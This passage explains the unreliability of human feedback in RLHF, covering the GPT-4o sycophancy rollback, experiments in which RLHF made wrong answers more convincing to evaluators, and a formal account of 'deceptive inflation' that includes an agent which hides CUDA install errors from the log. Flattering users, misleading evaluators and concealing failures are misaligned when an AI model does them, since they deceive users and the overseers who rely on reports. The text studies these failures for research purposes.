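In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a main model in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. By April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On April 28, it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

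The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

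Many users like responses that agree with them, and collecting more ratings would not have corrected for this. Each rating may have accurately recorded that someone liked a response. The error came from using the ratings as evidence that the response was good for that person.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The small number of users who tested the update appeared to like it, and its standard evaluation results looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said concerns about a model's behavior could block future releases even when user tests looked good.

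The case shows that feedback from ordinary users can mislead both training and testing in a deployed product, but not how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, and noted that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* says more firmly that the user-feedback signal overpowered the main rewards, and suggests that reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise.

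### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF could make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. The models they used are now far out of date, but the experiment is still one of the most direct attempts to measure this effect with human evaluators.

One task came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests of their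 own. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct decisions and did not tell them which version of the model produced the output.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's earlier judgments of answers and arguments about the same kind of passage, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

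Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but people approved more of the outputs.

| Training reward | Increase in approval | Evaluation error, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
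| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. In the first reading setting, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading setting, 76% in the second and 90% in programming. The students put in at least as much effort on programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

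Changes in the model's outputs after RLHF may explain why people were fooled. Before RLHF, its arguments sometimes supported one answer and then the other, or used evidence that plainly didn't fit. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that students looked for. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the student could see its mistake.

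When Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on the gold labels, correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models.

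The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models even then. A larger model might do better on the tasks and have less to gain from persuasion, but it might also argue more convincingly when it was wrong. An experiment with small models can't show which effect would be stronger.

The programming reward came from two tests, not from people. Wen and colleagues found that it correlated with students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two students, so it imitated their judgments reasonably well. But students could have changed their standards as the programs became harder to read, for example by rejecting code they couldn't follow, while the tests stayed the same. The result shows that training on weak tests can produce programs that fool people who also use weak tests, but not that training on the students' own labels would have had the same effect.

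### A partial replication and its results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported a more serious problem with the reading task: the training code had cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. They asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened and full passages, and it judged that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no passage.

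The policy therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model had no direct way to recognize one. Almost the only way for the policy to earn a higher reward was to argue persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training code, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

They then corrected these problems and repeated the reading experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, used a newer model whose context window could fit it, and prompted the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% afterwards. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Access to the passage therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

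*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some merit, since evaluators do approve answers without opening the sources. But the evaluators in the study had three minutes to search the passage, and shortening the policy's copy doesn't represent a human limitation. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the model what it needs to answer.

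Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so their critique leaves part of the original finding untested. Even at 72% accuracy, the policy gave wrong answers that people might have found more convincing than before, because a model's remaining errors can become harder to spot even as its accuracy improves.

The programming experiment had milder problems. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In the second version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the result, but they did not rerun the training. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strongly that incentive affects ordinary training. The corrected reading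 experiment suggests that the effect can be much weaker when the policy can earn rewards by being right.

### Training on what the evaluator can see

In Lang and colleagues' mathematical model, the policy moves through a series of states, but the evaluator sees only observations of them, such as a log file. From these, the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and estimates the value of the work. The evaluator then chooses between two observed runs according to the Bradley–Terry model, using those estimates instead of the true values.

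Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If there is unlimited data and each series of states always produces the same observations, RLHF selects the policy with the highest average value as the evaluator estimates it, which Lang and colleagues call $J_{\text{obs}}$. The developer, however, wants the policy with the highest true average value, $J$.

For any one run, the overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$, to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

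- Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference policy. It looks better and leads the evaluator to overestimate it more.
- Overjustification occurs when a policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ but also a lower $J$. It reduces the evaluator's tendency to underestimate it, at a cost that makes its work worse overall.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning what to do next. Instead, the student spends the whole hour proving how much work they did. The advisor learns more about the past week, but the meeting is less useful.

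"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the truly best policy doesn't look best to the evaluator, and the policy that looks best isn't truly best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation describes what training selects and doesn't require the model to intend anything. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO learns from the same choices.

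### An agent that hides an error message

In one of the examples, an agent setting up a computer has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The installation succeeds half the time. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it.

Stopping after the driver has a true value of 1. A successful installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one with a visible error brings it to −4. A hidden failure is slightly worse, at −5, because the user would want to know about it. Hiding a failure produces exactly the same log as stopping after the driver.

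Suppose an evaluator who sees this short log thinks there is a 50% chance that it conceals a failure. The evaluator estimates the value of the agent's work as −2, the average of 1 and −5. That is better than the −4 for a visible failure, so the agent's work looks better to the evaluator when the agent hides failures.

| Choice after installing the driver | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
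|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

In this case of deceptive inflation, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, even though the agent that shows them does better work. The evaluator overestimates the result by 3 points when the installation fails, which is an average of 1.5 points over all runs.

A more suspicious evaluator could prevent this. If the evaluator believes with probability $q$ that a short log conceals a failure, it estimates the value as $1 - 6q$. Hiding errors stops being advantageous when this estimate falls below −4, which happens when $q$ is above 5/6, or about 83%.

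Too much suspicion causes a different problem, overjustification, in which RLHF selects a worse action because it proves that the agent hid nothing. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop, with a true value of 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4. Trying the installation and showing any error has an average value of only −2.5, but RLHF selects it because it looks better to the evaluator than stopping or hiding errors.

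These examples are deliberately simple, and Lang and colleagues tested them with simulated evaluators instead of people. Lang and colleagues also assume that evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model and hold consistent beliefs about what they can't see. Real evaluators may be less predictable. But the proofs show that hidden evidence alone can cause these failures, even with unlimited data and no careless answers.

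### When the true reward remains ambiguous

A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator saw and believed could try to correct for the missing evidence by training on each label as a judgment of the log instead of the full run. Lang and colleagues show that this can recover the true values in some cases but not in others.

Only the average value the evaluator assigns to all the runs that could have produced a given log can be inferred from labels. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, the labels show only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 on average. Both could be worth 11, or a success with errors set to be hidden could be worth 31 and an ordinary success −9.

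The evaluator would make the same choice in every comparison between logs under either set of values, so collecting more labels can't show which set is correct. If the method selected the second set, it would strongly reward the agent for hiding errors, even though it had modeled the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

Lang and colleagues express this condition in linear algebra. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that converts rewards for individual states into values for whole runs, and $\mathbf{B}$ the matrix that averages those values according to the evaluator's beliefs. The labels leave undetermined any change in values that could come from some set of rewards and that averages to zero for every possible observation:

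$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

If the only such change is zero, the labels determine the values of all runs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

In another example, hidden evidence is harmless in this respect. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. But the evaluator also sees runs that end in visible failure, and comparing these runs reveals the value of stopping after Python. Since the labels give the average value of stopping and silent success, the developer can work out the value of silent success too.

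Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. The correction found the best policy in three, although in one of those the labels still left the values ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. It failed in the CUDA example with equal chances of success and failure, where the agent still learned to hide errors.

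When the labels leave no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the estimated values. But the developer still needs a reasonable description of what each evaluator infers from missing evidence, and people rarely form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. If the labels leave an ambiguity, the developer needs different observations to resolve it. In the CUDA example, showing the evaluator the agent's commands as well as the log would let them distinguish the two kinds of success.

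## Absent, constructed and conflicting preferences

The last section covered errors on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a program works, but many labels concern questions that don't. Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a student who asks whether to report a friend for cheating, and 60 of them choose reply A. A reward model that fits this split scores A about 0.4 higher than the other reply, whatever the reason for the split.

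At least four things could explain the evaluators' disagreement. Some evaluators may have had no view and clicked anyway (a non-attitude). Others may have formed a view while answering, perhaps from whichever reply they read first (a constructed preference). Some may have taken "better" to mean kinder, while others took it to mean more practical. Or all 100 may have settled views that conflict. Each case needs a different test and a different response from the developer.

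| What lies behind the label | Test | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Show the same person the same pair again later | Drop the label or give it less weight |
| An opinion formed by the question | Change the wording, order or format | Improve the question, and rely on choices that survive the change |
| A different reading of the criterion | Ask evaluators what they took it to mean | Define the criterion or split it into several |
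| A stable preference that conflicts with other people's | Check that each person repeats their choice under one shared definition | Keep the individual votes and decide openly how to weigh them |

### Answers from people with no opinion

Survey researchers have known about non-attitudes for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later work found that adding a "don't know" option could change survey results greatly.

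Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behavior in PRISM, where people score answers from language models. One evaluator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. They found 44 cases in which one evaluator's scores for an identical prompt and response from the same model differed by at least 15 points, and they sorted these cases by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one evaluator |
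|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

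The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges went into that category. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and none of those was a non-attitude. PRISM therefore shows that people score greetings erratically, but it offers little evidence that they lack opinions on questions of value. The 25 cases also don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because the researchers classified only inconsistent scores.

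Ghafouri and colleagues also report two broader rates of inconsistency for PRISM, based on scores that the same person gave to very similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 19.9%, but the median evaluator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. The rates differ because the first counts every pair equally, while the second counts every evaluator equally. Suppose one evaluator is inconsistent on 8 of 80 pairs, and four others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5. Together they are inconsistent on 20 of 100 pairs, or 20%, but the median evaluator's rate is 60%.

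Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves about the same text. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, and someone can reasonably score two different answers 15 points apart. The published average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs is also hard to reconcile with the lower rate. If 547 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by at least 58 points on average, but the 44 identical cases among them differed by only 35. One of the published figures may cover a different set of pairs.

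A direct test is to show people the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The 59% rate is based on only 29 comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

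A repeat rate of 68% has at least two explanations. People might have a weak preference on every pair, since someone who picks A 80% of the time will repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Or they might have firm opinions on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). Showing each pair many times would separate the two explanations, because only random choices would split evenly in the long run.

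Stability also depends on what people judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale for qualities such as form and meaning. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. People may be more consistent when describing two texts than when deciding which one they would rather receive.

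Dropping weak preferences makes the remaining labels more reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on pairs where people had called one response much better. But this filter removes genuine but slight preferences along with near-random labels, and those slight preferences help a reward model learn the size of a difference.

### Opinions formed by the question

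Someone who has never considered a question may still give a thoughtful answer, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists have found that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead people to different choices, although the two phrases describe the same outcome.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They chose seven pairs of similar prompts that the same evaluators had rated, and judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. Evaluators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

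In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse. Evaluators reversed the expected order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. One evaluator gave 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version that asked for the cat's injuries and decline.

Wording does not explain all of this. In one pair of supposedly equivalent prompts, the first asks which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the second asks where its chief executive went to college. Someone concerned about privacy could reasonably object more to the second. People's judgments also vary when the wording stays the same, so a researcher would need to repeat some prompts unchanged and subtract that variation.

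*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found that changing the format of the question also altered preference labels, about as much as changing the person answering it. In the study, 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public RLHF data. Each student rated responses one at a time, and at another time chose between the two responses in each pair. The choice implied by a student's ratings matched their direct choice 60% of the time, and the direct choices of two different students matched 59% of the time.

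Most of those mismatches were mild. In about 28% of cases the student had a preference in one format and none in the other, while in 12% they preferred opposite responses. But the pairs that students strongly disagreed about in one format were mostly not the pairs they strongly disagreed about in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same set of pairs. A developer who drops "ambiguous" pairs may therefore be dropping pairs that are ambiguous only in the format they used.

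Rewording the instructions seems to have a smaller effect. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced annotators received paraphrased versions of the same instructions. Agreement stayed high, with a kappa of 0.80, and the researchers put the loss from paraphrasing at 0.07. They also cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72.

A constructed preference can still be worth learning. If someone chooses A under three of four wordings, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on this as a weak preference can be defensible. But the developer has to vary the wording to find out that the choice depends on it. With only one wording, the developer trains the reward model as if the choice would hold under any wording.

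### Filtering out inconsistent evaluators

Inconsistent evaluators in PluriHarms also gave lower harm ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the evaluators at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

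This shows that the choice of evaluators can decide many safety labels, but not that the new labels are better. Some labels would flip even if the researchers removed people at random, because many votes are close. The link between consistency and strictness may also come partly from the scale, because an evaluator who gives nearly every prompt 100 will look very strict and very consistent whether or not they read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

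Developers can't easily avoid inconsistent answers by recruiting different people, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. People who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, so carelessness doesn't fully explain it. Developers would have to repeat some questions during the work to find out whose answers are stable.

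### Whether missing a swap means having no preference

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choice while looking at the one they had rejected. They noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response labeled as their selection and were asked to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none of their four.

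One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

Wu argues that results like this challenge the assumption that people have stable preferences. But the page no longer showed the two responses side by side, so people could notice the swap only by remembering a text they had read briefly among many others. Someone can forget the wording of a response they chose and still make the same choice again. In 34.5% of swap trials, the person's written explanation matched the response they had originally chosen, although they didn't mention the swap. In another 21%, the explanation matched the replacement, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".

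Some participants may also have noticed a swap without reporting it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's explanation said the response was not the one they had selected, so someone who only criticized the response counted as having missed it. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did the initial coding of the explanations, although an explicit statement is fairly easy to code.

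If missing a swap meant having no preference, 91% of the choices would be random, and people would repeat their choices only about 55% of the time. The repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 68%. The comparison is rough because that study's participants judged answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs with large differences. A proper test would show Wu's participants the same pairs again and compare how often they repeat choices whose swaps they missed with how often they repeat unswapped choices. Wu leaves such repeat tests to future work.

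Earlier experiments suggest that swapping a person's choice can change what they prefer. Wu cites studies in which people later favored the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and in which reversing people's answers on a political survey shifted their voting intentions. But ordinary RLHF records the label before anyone could swap it, so Wu's human experiment is better evidence that people can't reliably explain their choices than that those choices reflected no real preference. The paper's other experiments, on AI judges and on reward models trained with deliberately reversed labels, address separate questions.

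### Working conditions that affect many evaluators

A person's judgment may also depend on how they feel at the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that evaluators under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and strong validation. Evaluators often work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same disturbing material, so strain could lead them to make the same errors.

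Suppose strain affects a fifth of all labels and makes evaluators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting reply. Across all labels, the chance of choosing it rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points. If that chance would otherwise have been 50%, it is now 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With a weak KL penalty of 0.1, a policy that started out writing both replies equally often would write the comforting one about 77% of the time.

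These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label harmful material, not from people who rank model responses. A company that records who made each judgment and when could test the hypothesis by checking whether evaluators' preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing prompts. It would have to rule out changes in the prompts, the instructions and the model as other explanations. A comforting style in a finished model is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the developer may have trained for it on purpose.

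### Different readings of one criterion

Evaluators may understand the same question differently, and repeating it won't reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. All three could pass a consistency test by giving the same answers every week. To find the difference, a developer can interview evaluators or check whether groups that agree on most items disagree on particular ones.

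Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found low agreement among experts. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of the scores, after a 90-minute session in which they practiced and discussed their differences. The intraclass correlations (ICCs), which measure agreement between raters, still ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities.

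Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a response states the AI's limitations. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, Expert C said they reserved high scores for responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

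Jafari and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about values, but part of it is about what "boundaries" covers. The developer could settle that part by asking two separate questions. The first is whether a response tells the user that it comes from an AI. This is a factual question, and the experts would probably agree on the answer almost every time. The second is whether every response should tell the user this, which depends on values, so the two experts might still disagree however much the question was clarified.

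### Experts with conflicting views

The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists also valued different things. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive a person away before they got help. Expert C emphasized culture and the user's circumstances, which are rarely clear from a single message. In Expert B's words, "There's no blood test for a good response." The ratings differed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide, and least on those about attention deficit disorder.

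For this reason, Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would solve the problem. The experts had already practiced together, and a longer session might only pressure them into agreeing on a score that hides their conflict without resolving it.

The study has only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it can show that such a conflict exists but not how common it is. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so there is no direct test of whether they would repeat their scores. The researchers interviewed them after the rating, and Wu's results are a reason for caution about explanations people give afterwards. Expert C's 332 identical scores are stronger evidence of a consistent standard than any explanation. The paper also describes 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so Expert C's high scores on them are hard to interpret.

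The low ICCs probably exaggerate how much the three experts would disagree in RLHF. The version of the ICC that Jafari and colleagues used counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If Expert C scored every response one point below Expert A, their ICC would fall, but they would choose the same response in every comparison. But strictness can't explain all the disagreement. Expert C's scores on boundaries barely varied, so Expert C would have had no preference in most comparisons, while Expert A often would have had one.

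### Hidden context

Preferences may conflict because people's circumstances differ in ways that aren't recorded in the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for missing information that affects the labels. The psychiatrists' priorities are one example. Another is the instructions given to labelers, when a dataset combines labels from people who judged helpfulness with labels from people who judged harmlessness and doesn't record which instructions each group had.

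Suppose users ask how much of a common painkiller they can take. Response A is short, and response B adds a warning for people who take blood thinners. For the 60% of users who don't take them, A is better by 1 point because it is quicker to read. For the other 40%, B is better by 10 points because it could prevent a serious mistake. If everyone chooses the response that is better for them, A gets 60% of the labels. But B is better on average, since its benefit across all users is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points, and A's is 0.6 × 1, or 0.6.

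A reward model trained on these labels would score A about 0.41 higher than B. With a KL penalty of 0.1, a policy that initially wrote both responses equally often would end up writing A about 98% of the time. More labels wouldn't help, because a label for B doesn't record how much the person cared.

Inconsistent choices on close calls can partly correct this, as in the earlier example of a new writing style. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, A gets only about 44% of the labels, and B correctly wins. But this correction works only when the majority's preference is weak. If A were better by 3 for the 60%, they would choose it 95% of the time, and A would win with 57% of the labels even though B's average benefit would still be more than twice as large.

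With more than two responses, the majority doesn't always win. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each alternative 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and gets the highest reward. If the developer removes C, A gets the higher reward. The response that training favors can therefore depend on a third response that no evaluator ranks first.

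### Averaging, distributions and personal models

Most developers handle conflicting preferences by averaging them, since a standard reward model gives each response one score for everyone. Averaging needs only one label per pair and no information about the evaluator, and it reduces random error. It is also useful when a developer has to choose one behavior for all users. In the example with three responses, averaging favors B, which nobody ranks last, and a developer could reasonably want that.

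But a broadly acceptable response can still be bad for some people. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgments about humanitarian aid, notes that Borda scoring can give the top rank to an option that harms a minority. Jafari and colleagues object that the average of several experts' scores may not match any of those experts' clinical approaches. A model trained on that average would follow a compromise that nobody had examined or chosen. Averaging also gives the most influence to the most common views among the evaluators, who may not resemble the users.

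A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Suppose one response is worth 5 to 80% of people and −10 to the other 20%, while another is worth 1 to everyone. The first has the higher average (2 versus 1), but a cautious developer could choose the second because it harms nobody. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes using this approach to detect when hidden context matters and to make models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

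The difficulty is estimating the range of scores from comparisons. Many of these models assume that the scores of A and B follow normal distributions with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$. If the scores vary independently, the chance of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, people prefer A 84% of the time. If both numbers are 10, the result is still 84%. The labels therefore can't show whether people differ mildly or enormously. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding rough quality ratings to settle this, and cites a 2025 test in which a model of this kind performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

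A wide range of scores may come from two groups with firm, opposite views or from one group that answers at random. A developer should protect a minority only in the first case. Showing some pairs to the same evaluators again would help distinguish the two cases. Even then, someone has to decide how to weigh a loss to one group against a gain to another.

Personalization avoids some of these trade-offs by learning a different reward for each user or group. In the painkiller example, a model with data on who took blood thinners could give each user the response that was better for them. *AllotNet* uses recorded information about each case to weight several sets of preferences. Other methods place users and responses in a shared space and predict that each user will prefer the closest responses, as political scientists do with voters and candidates.

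People don't always prefer personalized answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers that used their personal information with answers to the same queries that didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%, with the rest tied. When it was instructed to use personal details wherever possible, they preferred the personalized answer 34.6% of the time and the other 49.3%.

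Results also varied by model. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred personalized answers from Claude Opus 5 by 48.1% to 36.5%, but rejected those from Gemini 3.1 Pro by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the personal information made a large difference, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they suggest that the problem was partly how each model used the information. A reward model trained on the participants' clear preferences predicted such preferences for new people with 72.8% accuracy, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing reward models.

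Personalization also needs enough stable labels from each person, which are hard to get when people repeat only about two thirds of their choices. It can also give people what they like rather than what is good for them. A user who enjoys flattery would train a personal reward model to flatter, and consistency checks would not reveal the problem because the user's labels would be consistent. Personal models are therefore better suited to matters of taste, such as length and tone, than to medical advice or replies to someone in crisis.

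## What unreliable labels do to the trained model

Training uses only the recorded label, regardless of why it might be wrong. The easiest kind of error to analyze is a random flip, in which the dataset has some fixed probability of recording the response the evaluator didn't prefer. Misclicks and brief lapses of attention are close to random flips, but the errors of misled evaluators are not, because they depend on what the responses contain.

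### Random flips

Suppose evaluators prefer response A with probability $p$, and a fraction $e$ of the labels flip. The dataset then records A with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so A's lead over an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$. With a flip rate of 25%, a 73% preference for A appears in the data as 62%.

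A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the lead quadruples the number the developer needs. That number grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

| Flip rate | Signal that remains | Labels needed | Largest reward gap the labels can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times as many | 2.9 |
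| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 2.2 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times | 1.1 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 0.4 |

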